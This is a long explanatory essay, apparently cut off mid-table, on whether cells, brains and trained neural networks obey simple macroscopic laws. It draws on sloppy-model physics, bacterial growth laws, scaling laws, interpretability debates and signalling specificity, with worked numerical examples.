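Brash is fairly hopeful about finding simple patterns. He thinks that constraints shape the behaviour of organisms more than triggering events do. When someone plucks a guitar string, for example, the pluck starts the sound, but the string's fixed ends limit which notes can last. A string whose lowest note is 110 hertz can also sound at 220 or 330, but not at 150, and studying only the plucks would not explain why. Brash suggests that some organisms, which he calls "eigenisms", may likewise have only certain separate states open to them. He also expects that doctors may have to control some conditions through a distributed "sheet" of points,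 because no single point is enough. If he is right, biologists should stop looking for simple pathways and look for simple laws elsewhere.

Brash had earlier joined Bizzarri and four other biologists in an appeal to move beyond "necessary and sufficient", titled *A call for a better understanding of causation in cell biology*. Some biologists defend the phrase. In *A myopic view of "necessity and sufficiency"*, Anderson and Sternberg (2019) reject a proposal that neuroscientists abandon it. Tests of necessity and sufficiency remain useful if people don't read too much into them. A positive result shows that a gene has an effect in that setting, but a negative result doesn't show that it has none.

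### More than one way to divide a fly

Both of these arguments start from a given set of parts. William Wimsatt, a philosopher of biology at the University of Chicago, asked whether a complex system has only one correct set. In a 1974 essay, he compared a piece of granite with a fruit fly. Dividing the granite by chemical composition, density or how well it conducts heat gives much the same boundaries each time. Dividing the fly by organ, cell type or the chemical reactions inside it gives boundaries that cut across one another.

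The human pancreas is similarly hard to divide into parts. Anatomists treat it as one organ, but physiologists treat it as two, because most of it makes digestive juices while scattered clusters of cells release hormones such as insulin. Those clusters belong with the liver, muscles and fat in the system that controls blood sugar. Embryologists divide the pancreas differently again, into the two buds it grows from, which later fuse and both contribute to digestion and hormone release.

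Wimsatt developed the idea in *The Ontology of Complex Systems* (1994). He argued that some of the world falls into levels, such as atoms, molecules and cells, whose members interact mostly with things of about their own size. Nature is most regular and easiest to predict at these scales. In more complicated systems, people have to rely on perspectives, such as anatomy or genetics, each of which answers certain questions well and ignores others. Sometimes even the perspectives overlap so much that nobody can say which of them a problem belongs to. Wimsatt called this a causal thicket and thought it was common in minds and societies. Chronic back pain is a plausible example, because it can depend on a damaged disc, oversensitive nerves, the patient's expectations and trouble at work, and each of these can make the others worse.

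Wimsatt counted a thing as real if people could detect it in several independent ways, so he didn't think all divisions were equally good. The anatomist's organs and the physiologist's control systems both meet this test. A thicket has more real parts than anyone can fit into one scheme. Wentworth could still be right that the system determines which units work, but it might determine several sets of units.

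Each perspective could then have few-factor concepts, but their lists of causes might be incomplete. An anatomist's short list may hold only until something changes that anatomists don't study. This is a serious worry about any claim to have found all the causes of something in a cell or a brain. It is also hard to test, because there is no agreed way to measure thickets, and a real one may look just like a subject nobody has worked out yet.

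### Simple models and the people who need them

In *The Brain Abstracted* (2024), Mazviita Chirimuuta, a philosopher at the University of Edinburgh, argues that the brain is too complicated to study without simplifying it, and that the resulting models reflect the needs of scientists as well as the brain. Her argument is a reason for caution when researchers seem to have found simple units.

The reflex is one of her historical cases. Early in the twentieth century, many physiologists hoped to explain behaviour as a combination of reflexes, fixed links between a stimulus and a movement, like the knee jerk. Charles Sherrington, who led this research, wrote in 1906 that the simple reflex was "a convenient, if not a probable, fiction", because all parts of the nervous system connect with one another. He got clean reflexes partly by simplifying the animal itself. He cut the connections between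 its spinal cord and brain, which removed many of the influences that would have complicated the response.

A curve drawn through averages of a neuron's responses can similarly look like a precise law, even though the response to the same picture varies from one showing to the next. If the neuron fires 10 times on average with a typical spread of 3, the average over 100 independent showings has a spread of only 0.3. The animal has to act on a single showing, though it can draw on many neurons at once.

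Chirimuuta thinks scientific knowledge is more like touch than sight, because a hand learns about an object by pressing on it and may change its shape. She does not accuse neuroscientists of inventing the patterns they find. If she is right, a simple model that works in the laboratory is weak evidence that the brain itself is simple, though the brain may still have simple laws. Researchers can test how much a particular model depends on laboratory conditions by trying it on an animal that moves freely and looks at ordinary scenes. The gas law for pressure passes the equivalent test easily, because it works as well in a car tyre as in a physicist's apparatus.

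### Two readings of the bitter lesson

The history of AI gives people another reason to expect a tangle, because the most successful programs came from researchers who stopped building in their own theories of thought. Sutton (2019), a pioneer of programs that learn by trial and error, gives examples in *The Bitter Lesson*. Researchers spent years giving chess programs a human understanding of the game, but the program that beat the world champion in 1997 relied on massive search. The same happened in Go about 20 years later, with programs that also learned by playing against themselves. In a 1970s speech recognition contest, statistical methods beat programs that contained knowledge of words, speech sounds and the human vocal tract.

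Sutton's main conclusion is that general methods win if they can use ever more computing power. His second is that "the actual contents of minds are tremendously, irredeemably complex". He tells researchers to stop looking for simple ways to think about those contents, even where they concern things like space, objects or symmetries. On this reading, a mind is as complicated as the world it has learned about, and nobody should expect a short account of either.

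Wentworth takes the same history as support for his slogan that people don't get to choose the ontology. In his reading, the researchers chose the wrong basic units for chess or speech, and the methods that beat theirs let the problem determine the units. Sutton's essay partly fits this reading, because he wants programs that can find good approximations for themselves. But Wentworth expects many of the concepts those programs find to be simple once people know where to look, while Sutton calls the complexity endless.

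The contests in Sutton's history can't settle this, because they compared ways of building programs, and a program can win whether or not its insides are simple. One of his examples even points toward simple causes. He notes that modern vision networks kept convolution, in which the network applies one small set of weights at every position in the image. Connecting every point of a million-point image to every point of an equally large output takes a trillion weights, but a three-by-three convolution takes nine. The network can reuse those nine weights because of a simple fact about the world, that a cat looks much the same on the left of a picture as on the right. Many newer vision networks have dropped convolution, but they still typically apply the same weights to every patch of the image.

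The Stanford linguist Potts (2025) gives a similar example in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*. Early versions of the transformer, the design behind most language models, labelled each word with its absolute position in the text. This made the relation "three words back" a separate fact for each of the 997 pairs of positions that far apart in a 1,000-word text. Researchers who studied what the networks had learned found better ways to represent position, and these helped make today's very long inputs possible. Understanding the networks had led to a method that scaled and did not build in a human theory of language.

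The bitter lesson is strong evidence that people are bad at guessing the structure of a task in advance. It also makes it seem very unlikely that everything a mind knows has a short description. Some of what happens inside a mind could still follow simple laws.

### A terabyte in a paragraph

In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, an article for AI Frontiers, Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025) apply the worry about complexity to mechanistic interpretability, the effort to explain what a network does by finding the parts and connections responsible. They compare this to forecasting the weather by tracing every molecule in the air. A large model's weights fill terabytes, and they doubt that anyone could reduce its behaviour to an explanation of less than a kilobyte, or about a paragraph, which would be a compression of roughly a billion to one. If that were possible, they argue,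 engineers could probably have built a far smaller model in the first place.

The argument works against a paragraph meant to replace the whole model, but most explanations aren't meant to do that. A telephone directory with a million random seven-digit numbers contains about 3 megabytes of incompressible information, yet one sentence explains how to look up a name. Much of a network's bulk may similarly consist of facts about the world, with simpler machinery for using them. The network may also mix the facts and the machinery so thoroughly that no such sentence exists, and we can't tell which is true from the size of the file.

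Their point about edge cases is harder to answer. A model needs much of its complexity to handle cases where no simple rule gives the right answer, and a short explanation tends to leave those cases out. An explanation that covers 99.9 per cent of a billion requests still misses a million. The missed requests are often the dangerous ones, and an attacker can search for them.

Hendrycks and Hiscott also point to the field's record. Researchers thought they had found what one neuron in the language model BERT responded to, but the pattern vanished when they tried a different set of sentences. A Google DeepMind team spent months finding the parts of a 70-billion-parameter model that carried out one task, but those parts worked less well when the task's format changed slightly. In November 2026, *Understanding AI from the Inside* reported that explanations were still often incomplete and that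 most methods for finding circuits were still limited to explaining the choice of one specific token, a word or piece of a word.

Potts replies that biologists have not given up on organisms, and that a network should be easier to understand than an organism because it is a closed, deterministic system that people built. Researchers have full access to a network, so they can change any weight and rerun the same input. This makes it much easier to check whether a list of causes is complete, but doesn't guarantee that the list will be short.

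Even the sceptics allow that simpler descriptions may work at a higher level. *The limited upside of interpretability* suggests that running a complex AI may be the fastest way to predict it in detail, but that coarse-grained models could make reliable predictions of limited scope. Hendrycks and Hiscott prefer to study patterns of activity spread across many neurons, and say this approach has already made models more honest and harder to attack. If adjusting one such pattern reliably changes how honest a model is, honesty has at least one simple cause at that level, however tangled the neurons are. Researchers would still have to find out what else affects honesty.

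## The view that the whole obeys simple laws even if the parts are tangled

Many physicists look for macroscopic variables and accept that the parts of a system may stay tangled. Proteins and neurons interact too strongly for the averaging that works in a gas, so physicists need another reason to expect simple laws there. One of the best developed reasons comes from fitting models with dozens of adjustable parameters to data. The fit rarely determines the parameters' values, yet the model often predicts well.

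### Stiff and sloppy combinations

Suppose a cell destroys a protein by two routes, at rates a and b. An experimenter can measure how fast the protein disappears, which gives the sum a + b, but can't observe the routes separately. Even if the experimenter measures the sum as 100 units to within 1 per cent, they know almost nothing about either rate, because the two could be 50 and 50, or 90 and 10.

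The Fisher information matrix extends this idea to models with any number of parameters. It measures how much a model's predictions change when the parameters change slightly. If the model predicts measurements y₁, y₂ and so on, each with a typical error σ, the entry for two parameters θ_j and θ_k is

g_jk = Σᵢ (∂yᵢ/∂θ_j)(∂yᵢ/∂θ_k) ÷ σ²

Here ∂yᵢ/∂θ_j is the rate at which prediction i changes as θ_j increases. (For a model that predicts the probability P of each outcome, g_jk is minus the average of ∂²log P/∂θ_j∂θ_k.) The protein example has one measurement, y = a + b, with an error of 1. Both derivatives equal 1, so every entry is 1:

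| | a | b |
|---|---|---|
| **a** | 1 | 1 |
| **b** | 1 | 1 |

An eigenvector of a matrix is a direction that the matrix only stretches or shrinks, and its eigenvalue is the factor by which it is scaled. This matrix turns (1, 1), which means raising both rates together, into (2, 2), so the eigenvalue in that direction is 2. It turns (1, −1), which means raising a and lowering b, into (0, 0), so the eigenvalue there is 0. The uncertainty left by the data along a direction is one over the square root of its eigenvalue. Combinations with large eigenvalues are called stiff, because a small change in them visibly alters the predictions, and those with small eigenvalues are called sloppy.

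Eigenvalues are rarely exactly zero in practice. Suppose a second instrument responds weakly to the difference between the rates, reading 0.01 × (a − b) with the same error of 1. The eigenvalues become 2 and 0.0002, so the uncertainty is 100 times larger along the sloppy direction than along the stiff one. The experimenter knows the sum to within 1 unit and the difference to within 100, which leaves each rate uncertain by about 50.

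This ignorance often does no harm. The experimenter can predict accurately how much protein will remain in an hour, because that depends only on the sum. *Sloppiness and Emergent Theories in Physics, Biology, and Beyond* (Transtrum, Machta and colleagues, 2015) explains that this works only if the new prediction depends on the same stiff combinations as the old data. A stiff combination can therefore be an excellent summary but stop being enough when someone changes one of its components. If a drug blocked one route, for example, the protein would disappear at the rate of the other route alone, which could be almost anything from 0 to 100.

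### Seventeen models of living cells

In *Universally Sloppy Parameter Sensitivities in Systems Biology Models*, Gutenkunst, Waterfall and colleagues (2007) looked for this pattern in 17 published models of processes such as daily rhythms, metabolism and signalling, with between about ten and more than 200 parameters each. For each model, they calculated how small percentage changes in the parameters would alter the levels of all its molecules over time. Every model was sloppy, and in all but one the largest eigenvalue was more than a million times the smallest, so the data would leave the sloppiest parameter combination more than a thousand times as uncertain as the stiffest.

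One of the 17 models describes how rat cells respond to growth factors. Its 48 parameters were fitted to just 68 data points. Afterwards the plausible range for every parameter still spanned more than a factor of 50, but the model made usefully precise predictions about interventions, and experiments confirmed some of them. Measuring the parameters one at a time would have been a poor substitute for fitting them together. Gutenkunst and colleagues found that such measurements have to be both very precise and complete, since one badly known parameter often ruins the predictions. In the protein example, knowing b exactly doesn't help predict the sum if a is uncertain by 50.

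The stiff combinations typically mixed many different parameters, so nobody could pick out three of the 48 reactions as the important ones and ignore the rest. The study is therefore evidence for simple laws but not for simple parts. It also found no sharp boundary between combinations that matter and combinations that don't, because the eigenvalues were spaced roughly evenly on a logarithmic scale. If each eigenvalue is a tenth of the one before, the fourth combination affects the predictions about 3 per cent as much as the first. A few combinations are then enough for a rough prediction, and a more exact one needs more of them.

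These tests used models, and a real cell may contain interactions that the models leave out. Another problem is that the eigenvalues depend on how the parameters are written. According to Transtrum and colleagues, switching a rate from hertz to kilohertz multiplies some entries of the matrix by a thousand or more without changing any prediction. Using percentage changes removes the problem of units. Transtrum and colleagues also describe a measure that doesn't depend on how the parameters are written, the width of the full set of predictions a model can make. That set is shaped like a ribbon, with each dimension much narrower than the last, so the small number of important dimensions is not just a result of notation.

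### How a hierarchy appears

Familiar laws of physics seem to get their simplicity in the same way. Machta, Chachra and colleagues (2013), in *Parameter Space Compression Underlies Emergent Theories and Predictive Models*, studied particles that hop along a line of sites. At each step a particle stays put or moves up to three sites in either direction, and seven parameters give the chances of these options. After one step, counting the particles at each site measures all seven parameters equally well. After several steps, the counts mostly show whether particles are appearing or vanishing, how fast they drift as a group, and how fast they spread out. These are the three quantities in the standard equation for diffusion.

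The other details of a hopping rule have little effect on the distribution of particles after many steps. Under one rule, for example, all seven options are equally likely. Under another, particles never hop exactly two sites, and the other five options are equally likely. The average squared hop is 4 under both rules (28/7 and 20/5). After one step, the rules are easy to distinguish because only the first puts any particles two sites from the start. After 100 steps, both produce nearly the same bell curve, with a typical spread of 20 sites, and distinguishing them would require observing millions of particles.

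The hopping particles in the first test ignore one another, as gas molecules nearly do. The second, harder test used the Ising model, a grid of tiny magnets that each point up or down and influence their neighbours. Machta and colleagues used a 64 by 64 grid and gave the model 13 parameters, one for an outside magnetic field and the rest for the influence of nearby magnets. They set it at its critical temperature, where patches of aligned magnets form at every size and the ordinary averaging argument fails. Then they repeatedly discarded half of the magnets they were observing, in a checkerboard pattern. Two combinations of parameters, the outside field and the distance from the critical temperature, remained almost as easy to measure as before. The others became harder to measure with each round. So a system can obey simple laws even when its parts interact strongly.

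Both models became sloppy only when coarse-graining hid some of the detail from the researchers. Machta and colleagues expect sloppiness to vanish from cell biology too if experimenters measure one parameter at a time. In diffusion, a hop is clearly smaller than the scale of the observations, and physicists can derive the simple law from that difference. The researchers acknowledge that many biological models have no such separation of scales, so the sloppiness of these models has been observed but not yet fully derived.

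### A law of bacterial growth

Biologists have found at least one law of this kind in a living cell. Matthew Scott, Terence Hwa and colleagues published it in 2010, building on observations that microbiologists in Copenhagen had made in the 1950s. It concerns ribosomes, the machines that make a cell's proteins, including the proteins in new ribosomes. Let r be the amount of ribosomes per unit of protein, and let r₀ be the part of it that contributes nothing to growth. If each working unit of ribosome makes κ units of protein an hour, a cell with total protein P gains κ(r − r₀)P an hour. The growth rate λ is that gain divided by P, so

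λ = κ(r − r₀), or r = r₀ + λ/κ

Ribosome content should therefore rise in a straight line with growth rate, whatever food the bacteria are eating, and in *E. coli* it does. Most of a bacterium's RNA is in its ribosomes, so the researchers used the ratio of RNA to protein to measure r. They found that r₀ is about 0.09 and κ is about 4.5 per hour. A culture that doubles every 83 minutes (λ = 0.5) then has a ratio of about 0.20, and one that doubles every 28 minutes (λ = 1.5) has a ratio of about 0.42.

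Growth rate is not the whole story, however. When the researchers slowed growth with an antibiotic that obstructs ribosomes, the ribosome content went up, because the cells made more ribosomes to compensate. The points fell on a second straight line, r = r_max − λ/ν, where r_max is about 0.76 and ν measures how good the food is. Both lines hold at once, which gives

λ = (r_max − r₀) ÷ (1/κ + 1/ν)

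With the quality of the food, ν, held at 3, halving the speed of the ribosomes lowers the growth rate by 29 per cent, from 1.21 to 0.86, and raises the ribosome ratio from 0.36 to 0.47. Two adjustable factors, ribosome speed and food quality, predict the behaviour of a cell that contains thousands of kinds of molecule.

The law also held when Scott and colleagues forced cells to make large amounts of a useless protein. Growth slowed in a straight line as the useless protein's share rose, and the line would reach zero at about half of the cell's total protein. The simple derivation breaks down when *E. coli* grows very slowly. In 2016 Hwa's group reported that ribosomes then work at about half their top speed and that many of them are idle, so the straight line is most reliable at moderate and fast growth. These corrections resemble the ones that the gas law needs at high density. Researchers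 have since found a similar line in yeast, whose cells are much more complicated.

### Why life might have few dimensions

In *Dimensional Reduction in Complex Living Systems* (2021), the physicists Jean-Pierre Eckmann and Tsvi Tlusty give a general reason to expect simple laws in living things beyond a few lucky cases. They argue that the physical world is smooth and far from random, and that organisms evolve to respond to the few aspects of it that matter to them. In their example, a protein that has to bend like a hinge needs a flexible region between two stiff ones, and a huge number of different sequences can provide it. The sequence has hundreds of dimensions, but the useful motion has only a few. They also warn that large data sets can look low-dimensional for reasons unrelated to life, so researchers have to rule those out first.

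*Complex versus Complicated Systems Biology, Universality versus Detailed Modelling* (2026) attributes the simple behavior of cells to their need for stability. Chemical reactions in a cell are noisy and its surroundings keep changing, so a successful cell must return to its working state after most disturbances. Selection strengthens this return in nearly every direction in which the cell's state can change. The return stays weak in a few directions because the cell must also adapt to new conditions, and its responses to very different stresses follow those few directions.

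Tangled interactions can even help to produce a law. In 1972 the ecologist Robert May asked when a community of species that affect each other at random would be stable. Let S be the number of species, C the fraction of pairs that interact, and σ the typical strength of an interaction compared with each species' tendency to limit its own numbers. For a large community, the condition is

σ√(SC) < 1

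If σ is 0.1 and half of all pairs interact, the figure for a community of 100 species is 0.71, and the community is stable. With 250 species the figure is 1.12, and a small disturbance grows. Stability depends on three numbers (σ, the number of species and the share of pairs that interact), although 250 species form more than 30,000 possible pairs.

Nemenman and Mehta (2025), in *Randomness with constraints*, propose using random models with constraints as a general way to model living things. In the 1950s, the physicist Eugene Wigner similarly replaced the unknown forces inside a heavy atomic nucleus with random numbers and correctly predicted the spacing of its energy levels. Nemenman and Mehta review random models that reproduce the statistics of neural activity in mice and zebrafish, and others that match patterns in microbial communities. In one theoretical study, adding a small amount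 of random interaction to a carefully structured ecosystem made its large-scale properties indistinguishable from those of a random one.

This method predicts only what is typical, so a conservationist can't use May's condition to work out which species will die out. Nemenman and Mehta also say that nobody yet knows why random models work so well, or how to tell in advance which constraints a particular system needs.

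### A fluid without a gas law

Even pressure does not always obey a simple law. The gas law is an equation of state, which gives the pressure from properties of the fluid alone. Physicists use fluids of self-propelled particles as models of bacteria and of tiny chemically driven beads. Solon, Fily and colleagues (2015) showed in *Pressure is not a state function for generic active fluids* that such fluids generally have no equation of state, because the pressure they exert also depends on the properties of the wall.

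The cause is torque, or twisting force. When an elongated swimmer runs into a wall, it keeps pushing, and the wall gradually turns it until it swims along the surface and no longer pushes against it. A stiffer wall turns swimmers faster, so they exert less pressure on it. Walls also twist the elongated molecules of an ordinary gas, but the way a molecule points does not determine the way it travels, so the pressure stays the same.

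For elliptical swimmers that do not affect one another, Solon and colleagues derived a formula. Let P₀ be the pressure that the same swimmers would exert if walls could not turn them. Then

P/P₀ = (1 − e^(−s)) ÷ s

where s compares how strongly the wall turns a swimmer with how quickly the swimmer changes direction at random. It is proportional to the stiffness of the wall. For a very soft wall, s is near 0 and the pressure is close to P₀. At s = 1 the pressure is 63 per cent of P₀, and a wall four times as stiff lowers it to 25 per cent.

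Solon and colleagues simulated 10,000 particles in a box with a movable partition in the middle, whose right face was four times as stiff as its left. With an ordinary gas the partition would stay in place, but with elliptical swimmers it slid to the right because the swimmers on that side pushed less. By the formula above, it should stop when the right-hand chamber is about 2.6 times as crowded as the left.

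An exception is a fluid of spherical particles that neither walls nor other particles can turn. It obeys a gas law in which an effective temperature, set mainly by swimming speed, replaces the real one. Nikola, Solon and colleagues (2016), in *Active particles with soft and curved walls*, found that such particles press unevenly on a wavy wall, but that the average pressure over the whole wall still follows the law. Yu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Pressure in active matter*, review the evidence since then, including experiments with gold-and-platinum beads that swim in hydrogen peroxide. When the beads are sparse, they settle under gravity as a gas at a higher temperature would. Yu, Li and colleagues conclude that the law is fragile. It can fail when particles align with their neighbours or slow down in crowds, and many bacteria do both. Solon and colleagues left open whether the law holds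 for swimmers that exchange momentum with the liquid around them, as bacteria in open water do. Their models are closer to bacteria that crawl on a surface.

In the formula for elliptical swimmers, pressure still has only a few causes, but one of them is now the wall, so pressure is no longer a property of the fluid alone. Someone who tested such a fluid with only one kind of wall would find a simple law relating pressure to density and speed, and would not discover that the law was incomplete until the wall changed. A macroscopic law in a cell could easily have a hidden condition like this. The growth law had one, since ribosome content follows growth rate alone only as long as nothing interferes with the ribosomes.

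### Laws of training

The best-known macroscopic laws for neural networks are scaling laws. They describe the loss, a measure of how wrong a network's predictions are on average. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) reports that within a family of similar designs, the final loss follows a power law in the size of the network, the amount of data and the amount of computation. An early study at OpenAI in 2020 found that when data and computation were plentiful, the loss of language models was proportional to N^(−0.076), where N is the number of connection strengths, so a network ten times larger had a loss about 16 per cent lower.

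These laws are reliable enough in practice that engineers use them to decide how to spend many millions of dollars on computing. They are less complete than the gas law. Simon and colleagues say that no theory can yet predict the exponents in realistic settings, despite some recent progress. The exponents may depend on the data, the network's design and the training method, so the three quantities are a complete list of causes only when all of those are fixed.

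Another regularity, which has a partial derivation, is that one number chosen by an engineer, the learning rate η, determines the steepest curvature of the loss in a network with millions of connections. During training, a program repeatedly changes the connection strengths in the direction that lowers the loss, by an amount proportional to η. Near the bottom of a valley with curvature c, a network at distance x from the lowest point moves to (1 − ηc)x. If c is larger than 2/η, each step overshoots by more than the last and the distance grows. With η at 0.01 the limit is 200, so the distance shrinks by a tenth with each step at a curvature of 190 and grows by a tenth at 210. In experiments that used the whole data set at every step, the steepest curvature rose during training until it reached roughly 2/η and then stayed there. The overshooting pushes the network towards flatter ground, which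 cancels any further rise.

Whole training runs can also be alike. For *The Training Process of Many Deep Networks Explores the Same Low-Dimensional Manifold* (2023), Mao, Griniasty and colleagues trained image classifiers in 2,296 ways, varying the design, size, training method and starting point. They saved about 70 snapshots of each, more than 150,000 in total, and described every snapshot by the probabilities it gave to ten possible labels for each of 50,000 training images. That description takes 450,000 independent numbers, but three dimensions captured 76 per cent of the structure in the distances between snapshots, and 50 dimensions captured 98 per cent. In a smaller test on a harder set of images, three dimensions captured 84 per cent. Networks of different designs took distinguishable paths, but the training method made little difference. Larger networks followed much the same path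 as smaller ones of similar design, but faster.

Some of this agreement was inevitable, because every network was trained towards the same correct labels. The comparison also covered only the training images. On new images, the typical error rate ranged from about 10 per cent for the best design to 40 per cent for the worst, even though the networks had followed similar paths in training. *An Analytical Characterization of Sloppiness in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that the low dimension comes from the task, and shows the same effect in linear networks, which are simple enough to analyse exactly. If that is right, we can learn about the images from the few dimensions, but much less about how any network works inside.

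Simon and colleagues think results like these are the beginnings of a theory they call learning mechanics. It would describe averages over many weights and examples, make numerical predictions, and deliberately leave out most of the detail. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) similarly prefers a "physics-like" theory that is approximately right about real networks over a "math-like" one that is exact about idealised ones.

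One small neural network, trained to add numbers on a clock face, where 9 plus 5 makes 2, comes close to behaving like a gas. Dmitry Vaintrob's *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning* describes an analysis showing that, to a good approximation, each neuron's incoming weights are a random draw from one fixed distribution. The network gets the right answers because the neurons' separate errors average out. Vaintrob uses the case to criticise singular learning theory, a rival mathematical account of training. That theory's predictions are exact for a fixed number of parameters and unlimited data, but real networks have so many parameters that they may never get near that limit. Describing training in terms of heat and energy doesn't guarantee that a particular approximation from physics applies to it.

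### Biology or physics

Researchers disagree about which science the study of trained networks should imitate. In the 2021 note *Analogies between Biology and Deep Learning*, Chris Olah, who helped found mechanistic interpretability, called such analogies underrated and observed that analogies to physics encourage people to zoom out. *Interpretability through two lenses* (2025) argues for zooming out. Its author credits the biological approach, which breaks a network into features and circuits, with practical successes such as finding bugs. But that approach yields millions of features, which can combine in an astronomical number of ways. The author would rather look for universal principles, and dreams of a second law of thermodynamics for language models.

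A commenter on the essay objected that a macroscopic variable may not reveal the failures that matter most. People can sometimes get a leading model to misbehave with a one-sentence rhyme, and an average over millions of parameters will not reveal that failure. Averages over behaviour have the same weakness. If a network's loss is 2 on ordinary requests and 10 on one request in a million, its average loss is 2.000008. The commenter also thought that a variable is worth having only if people can steer it predictably and with little effort. Safety measures usually act on particular outputs, and something like the entropy of a whole network is probably too coarse to guarantee that the next word is harmless.

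The objection about steering is weaker for training than for individual answers. Engineers already control the curvature of the loss through the learning rate. Simon and colleagues also describe a way of scaling networks that lets engineers find good settings on a small network and reuse them on a large one. But they concede that a mechanics of learning would be too low-level to settle questions about meaning by itself, and they expect to also need interpretability and a "psychology" that studies a model's goals and personality.

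The essay's author replied that the second law was meant to illustrate a guiding principle, such as the impossibility of perpetual motion. This answers the worry about rare failures better than it may seem to, because a law of this type applies to every machine, not just the average one. Training has some similar laws. For example, a network with two weights in a row, a and b, multiplies its input by ab. If training moves the weights smoothly downhill, a changes at a rate −bG and b at a rate −aG, where G is the slope of the loss with respect to the product ab. The rate of change of a² − b² is then −2abG + 2abG, which is zero. A network that starts at a = 3 and b = 1 will keep a² − b² at 8 however long it trains and whatever data it trains on. Larger networks have similar conserved quantities, though training in finite steps slowly changes them. These quantities constrain the weights of every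 network, but they don't predict how a network will respond to a hostile rhyme.

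## Whether thousands of interacting molecules and genes can have specific effects

The strongest evidence that living things are tangled comes from charts of signalling inside cells and from genetic studies that link thousands of DNA variants to a single trait. In both, almost everything seems to affect almost everything else. Yet adrenaline reliably speeds up the heart, and a drop of mating pheromone makes a yeast cell mate. Either the evidence exaggerates how tangled living things are, or cells can produce specific effects using parts that many processes share.

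### Charts that pool many cells

This contrast led Dumont, Dremier and colleagues (2002) to blame experimental methods for much of the tangle in the signalling literature.

One problem is that biologists find one link in liver cells and another in neurons, then draw both on the same chart as if every cell had both. Suppose there are 100 possible links and each type of cell has a random 20 of them. A chart that combines ten types will show about 89 links (1 − 0.8¹⁰ is 0.89), although each cell has only 20. Dumont, Pecasse and Maenhaut (2001) argued that any one type of cell has only some of the crosstalk that biologists report.

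Another problem is that many experiments use tumour cells, cell extracts, or cells that researchers have forced to make far too much of a protein. Suppose a protein strongly prefers partner A to partner B, and the cell contains 100 copies of A. If the cell makes 50 copies of the protein, nearly all of them will bind to A. If an experimenter makes the cell produce 1,000 copies, at least 900 will have no A to bind to, and many will bind to B instead, so the experiment shows a link that hardly exists in a normal cell.

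Over the past two decades, large-scale measurements have kept revealing crosstalk between signaling pathways. Noselli and Perrimon (2000) had suggested, in *Signal transduction. Are there close encounters between signaling pathways?*, that true crosstalk might not exist in normal mammalian cells, because pathways in worms and flies seemed to be separate. That suggestion now looks too strong. Bardwell thinks much of this crosstalk is useful, but adds in *Molecular Systems Biology at 20* that it can become harmful in disease.

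A computer model that joins 29 textbook human pathways gives a rough idea of how much of the tangle comes from pooling different tissues. On the combined chart, each of 76 receptors can influence all 67 of the proteins at the far end that switch genes on and off. When the proteins that a particular tissue lacks are removed, each receptor can still influence about 50 to 64 of them. Those numbers are probably too high, because the model counts 391 of its 735 components as present in every tissue for lack of data. Even so, separating the tissues seems to reduce the tangle without removing it.

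### What makes a signal specific

Bardwell and his colleagues found that "specific" has two meanings, which Haney, Bardwell and Nie (2010), in *Ultrasensitive Responses and Specificity in Cell Signaling*, define as ratios. For two pathways X and Y,

specificity of X = (output of X when signal X is on) ÷ (output of Y when signal X is on)

fidelity of X = (output of X when signal X is on) ÷ (output of X when signal Y is on)

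A pathway with specificity above 1 activates its own output more than the other pathway's. One with fidelity above 1 responds more to its own signal than to the other's. Yeast cells mate in response to pheromone and grow into long filaments when food is short, and the two pathways share several proteins. Suppose the responses have these strengths:

| Signal | Mating | Filaments |
|---|---|---|
| Pheromone | 80 | 20 |
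| Food shortage | 10 | 30 |

The mating pathway has a specificity of 80/20, or 4, and a fidelity of 80/10, or 8. The filament pathway has a specificity of 30/10, or 3, and a fidelity of 30/20, or 1.5. All four values are above 1, so the cell responds appropriately to both signals even though each signal also partly activates the other pathway.

If both signals act through one shared protein, and more of that protein always produces more of both responses, both pathways can have specificity but they can't both have fidelity. For example, if pheromone raises the protein's level higher than food shortage does, pheromone will also cause more filament growth than food shortage does, and the filament pathway's fidelity will be below 1. Haney and colleagues proved that this limit holds once the system has settled, however gradual or switch-like the responses are.

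Real cells avoid the problem in the proof by using other mechanisms besides the shared protein. In yeast, pheromone activates a protein called Fus3, which marks another protein, Tec1, for destruction. Filament growth needs Tec1, so this link keeps pheromone from triggering that growth by mistake. On a chart of the cell, the link would look like more crosstalk. Because extra links can help a cell keep its signals apart, the number of links is a poor measure of how tangled the cell is.

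Timing can also separate signals, which the proof doesn't rule out because it covers only systems that have settled. In a line of rat cells called PC12, the growth factors EGF and NGF activate the same cascade, a chain of proteins that switch one another on. EGF activates it briefly and the cells divide, while NGF keeps it active for hours and the cells grow projections like those of neurons.

The two ratios also help identify the most important causes. *Dissecting crosstalk induced by cell-cell communication using single-cell transcriptomic data* calculates them from gene activity in individual cells. For one gene, KRT5, it finds that three signals have higher fidelity than the rest and probably account for most of its regulation. That is fewer than a wiring chart would suggest, though the weaker signals are still present.

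### Computing with receptors that bind almost anything

In some pathways, sharing molecules may itself make a signal specific. Michael Elowitz's group at the California Institute of Technology studies bone morphogenetic proteins (BMPs), which guide the growth of bone, kidneys, eyes and many other tissues. BMPs are ligands, molecules that carry a signal by binding to a receptor. Mammals have more than ten BMPs and seven kinds of receptor subunit, and most BMPs bind to several receptors. The resulting complexes all activate the same messenger proteins inside the cell, called SMADs.

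Antebi, Linton and colleagues (2017) showed in *Combinatorial Signal Perception in the BMP Pathway* how cells can use seemingly messy interactions between ligands and receptors to respond to combinations of ligands. The ligands compete for receptors, and a ligand-receptor complex that forms easily may signal only weakly.

A simplified version of their model shows the effect. A cell has 100 copies each of receptors X and Y, and there is enough ligand to occupy them all. X binds ligand 1 ten times as tightly as ligand 2, and Y binds ligand 2 ten times as tightly as ligand 1. Each receptor sends 0.1 units of signal when it holds the ligand it binds more tightly, and 1 unit when it holds the other.

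If only ligand 1 is present, it fills every receptor. The X receptors send 10 units and the Y receptors send 100, for a total of 110. Ligand 2 alone also produces 110. If both are present in equal amounts, about 91 of the X receptors hold ligand 1 and 9 hold ligand 2, so together they send 91 × 0.1 + 9 × 1, or about 18 units. The Y receptors also send about 18, with the ligands' roles reversed, so the total is only 36, about a third of what either ligand produces alone.

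Cells with other receptors respond differently to the same ligands. In the table below, every cell has 200 receptors. Receptors W and Z have the same preferences as X and Y, but each sends 1 unit when it holds its preferred ligand and 0.1 when it holds the other.

| Receptors | Ligand 1 alone | Ligand 2 alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| X and Y | 110 | 110 | 36 |
| Only X | 20 | 200 | 36 |
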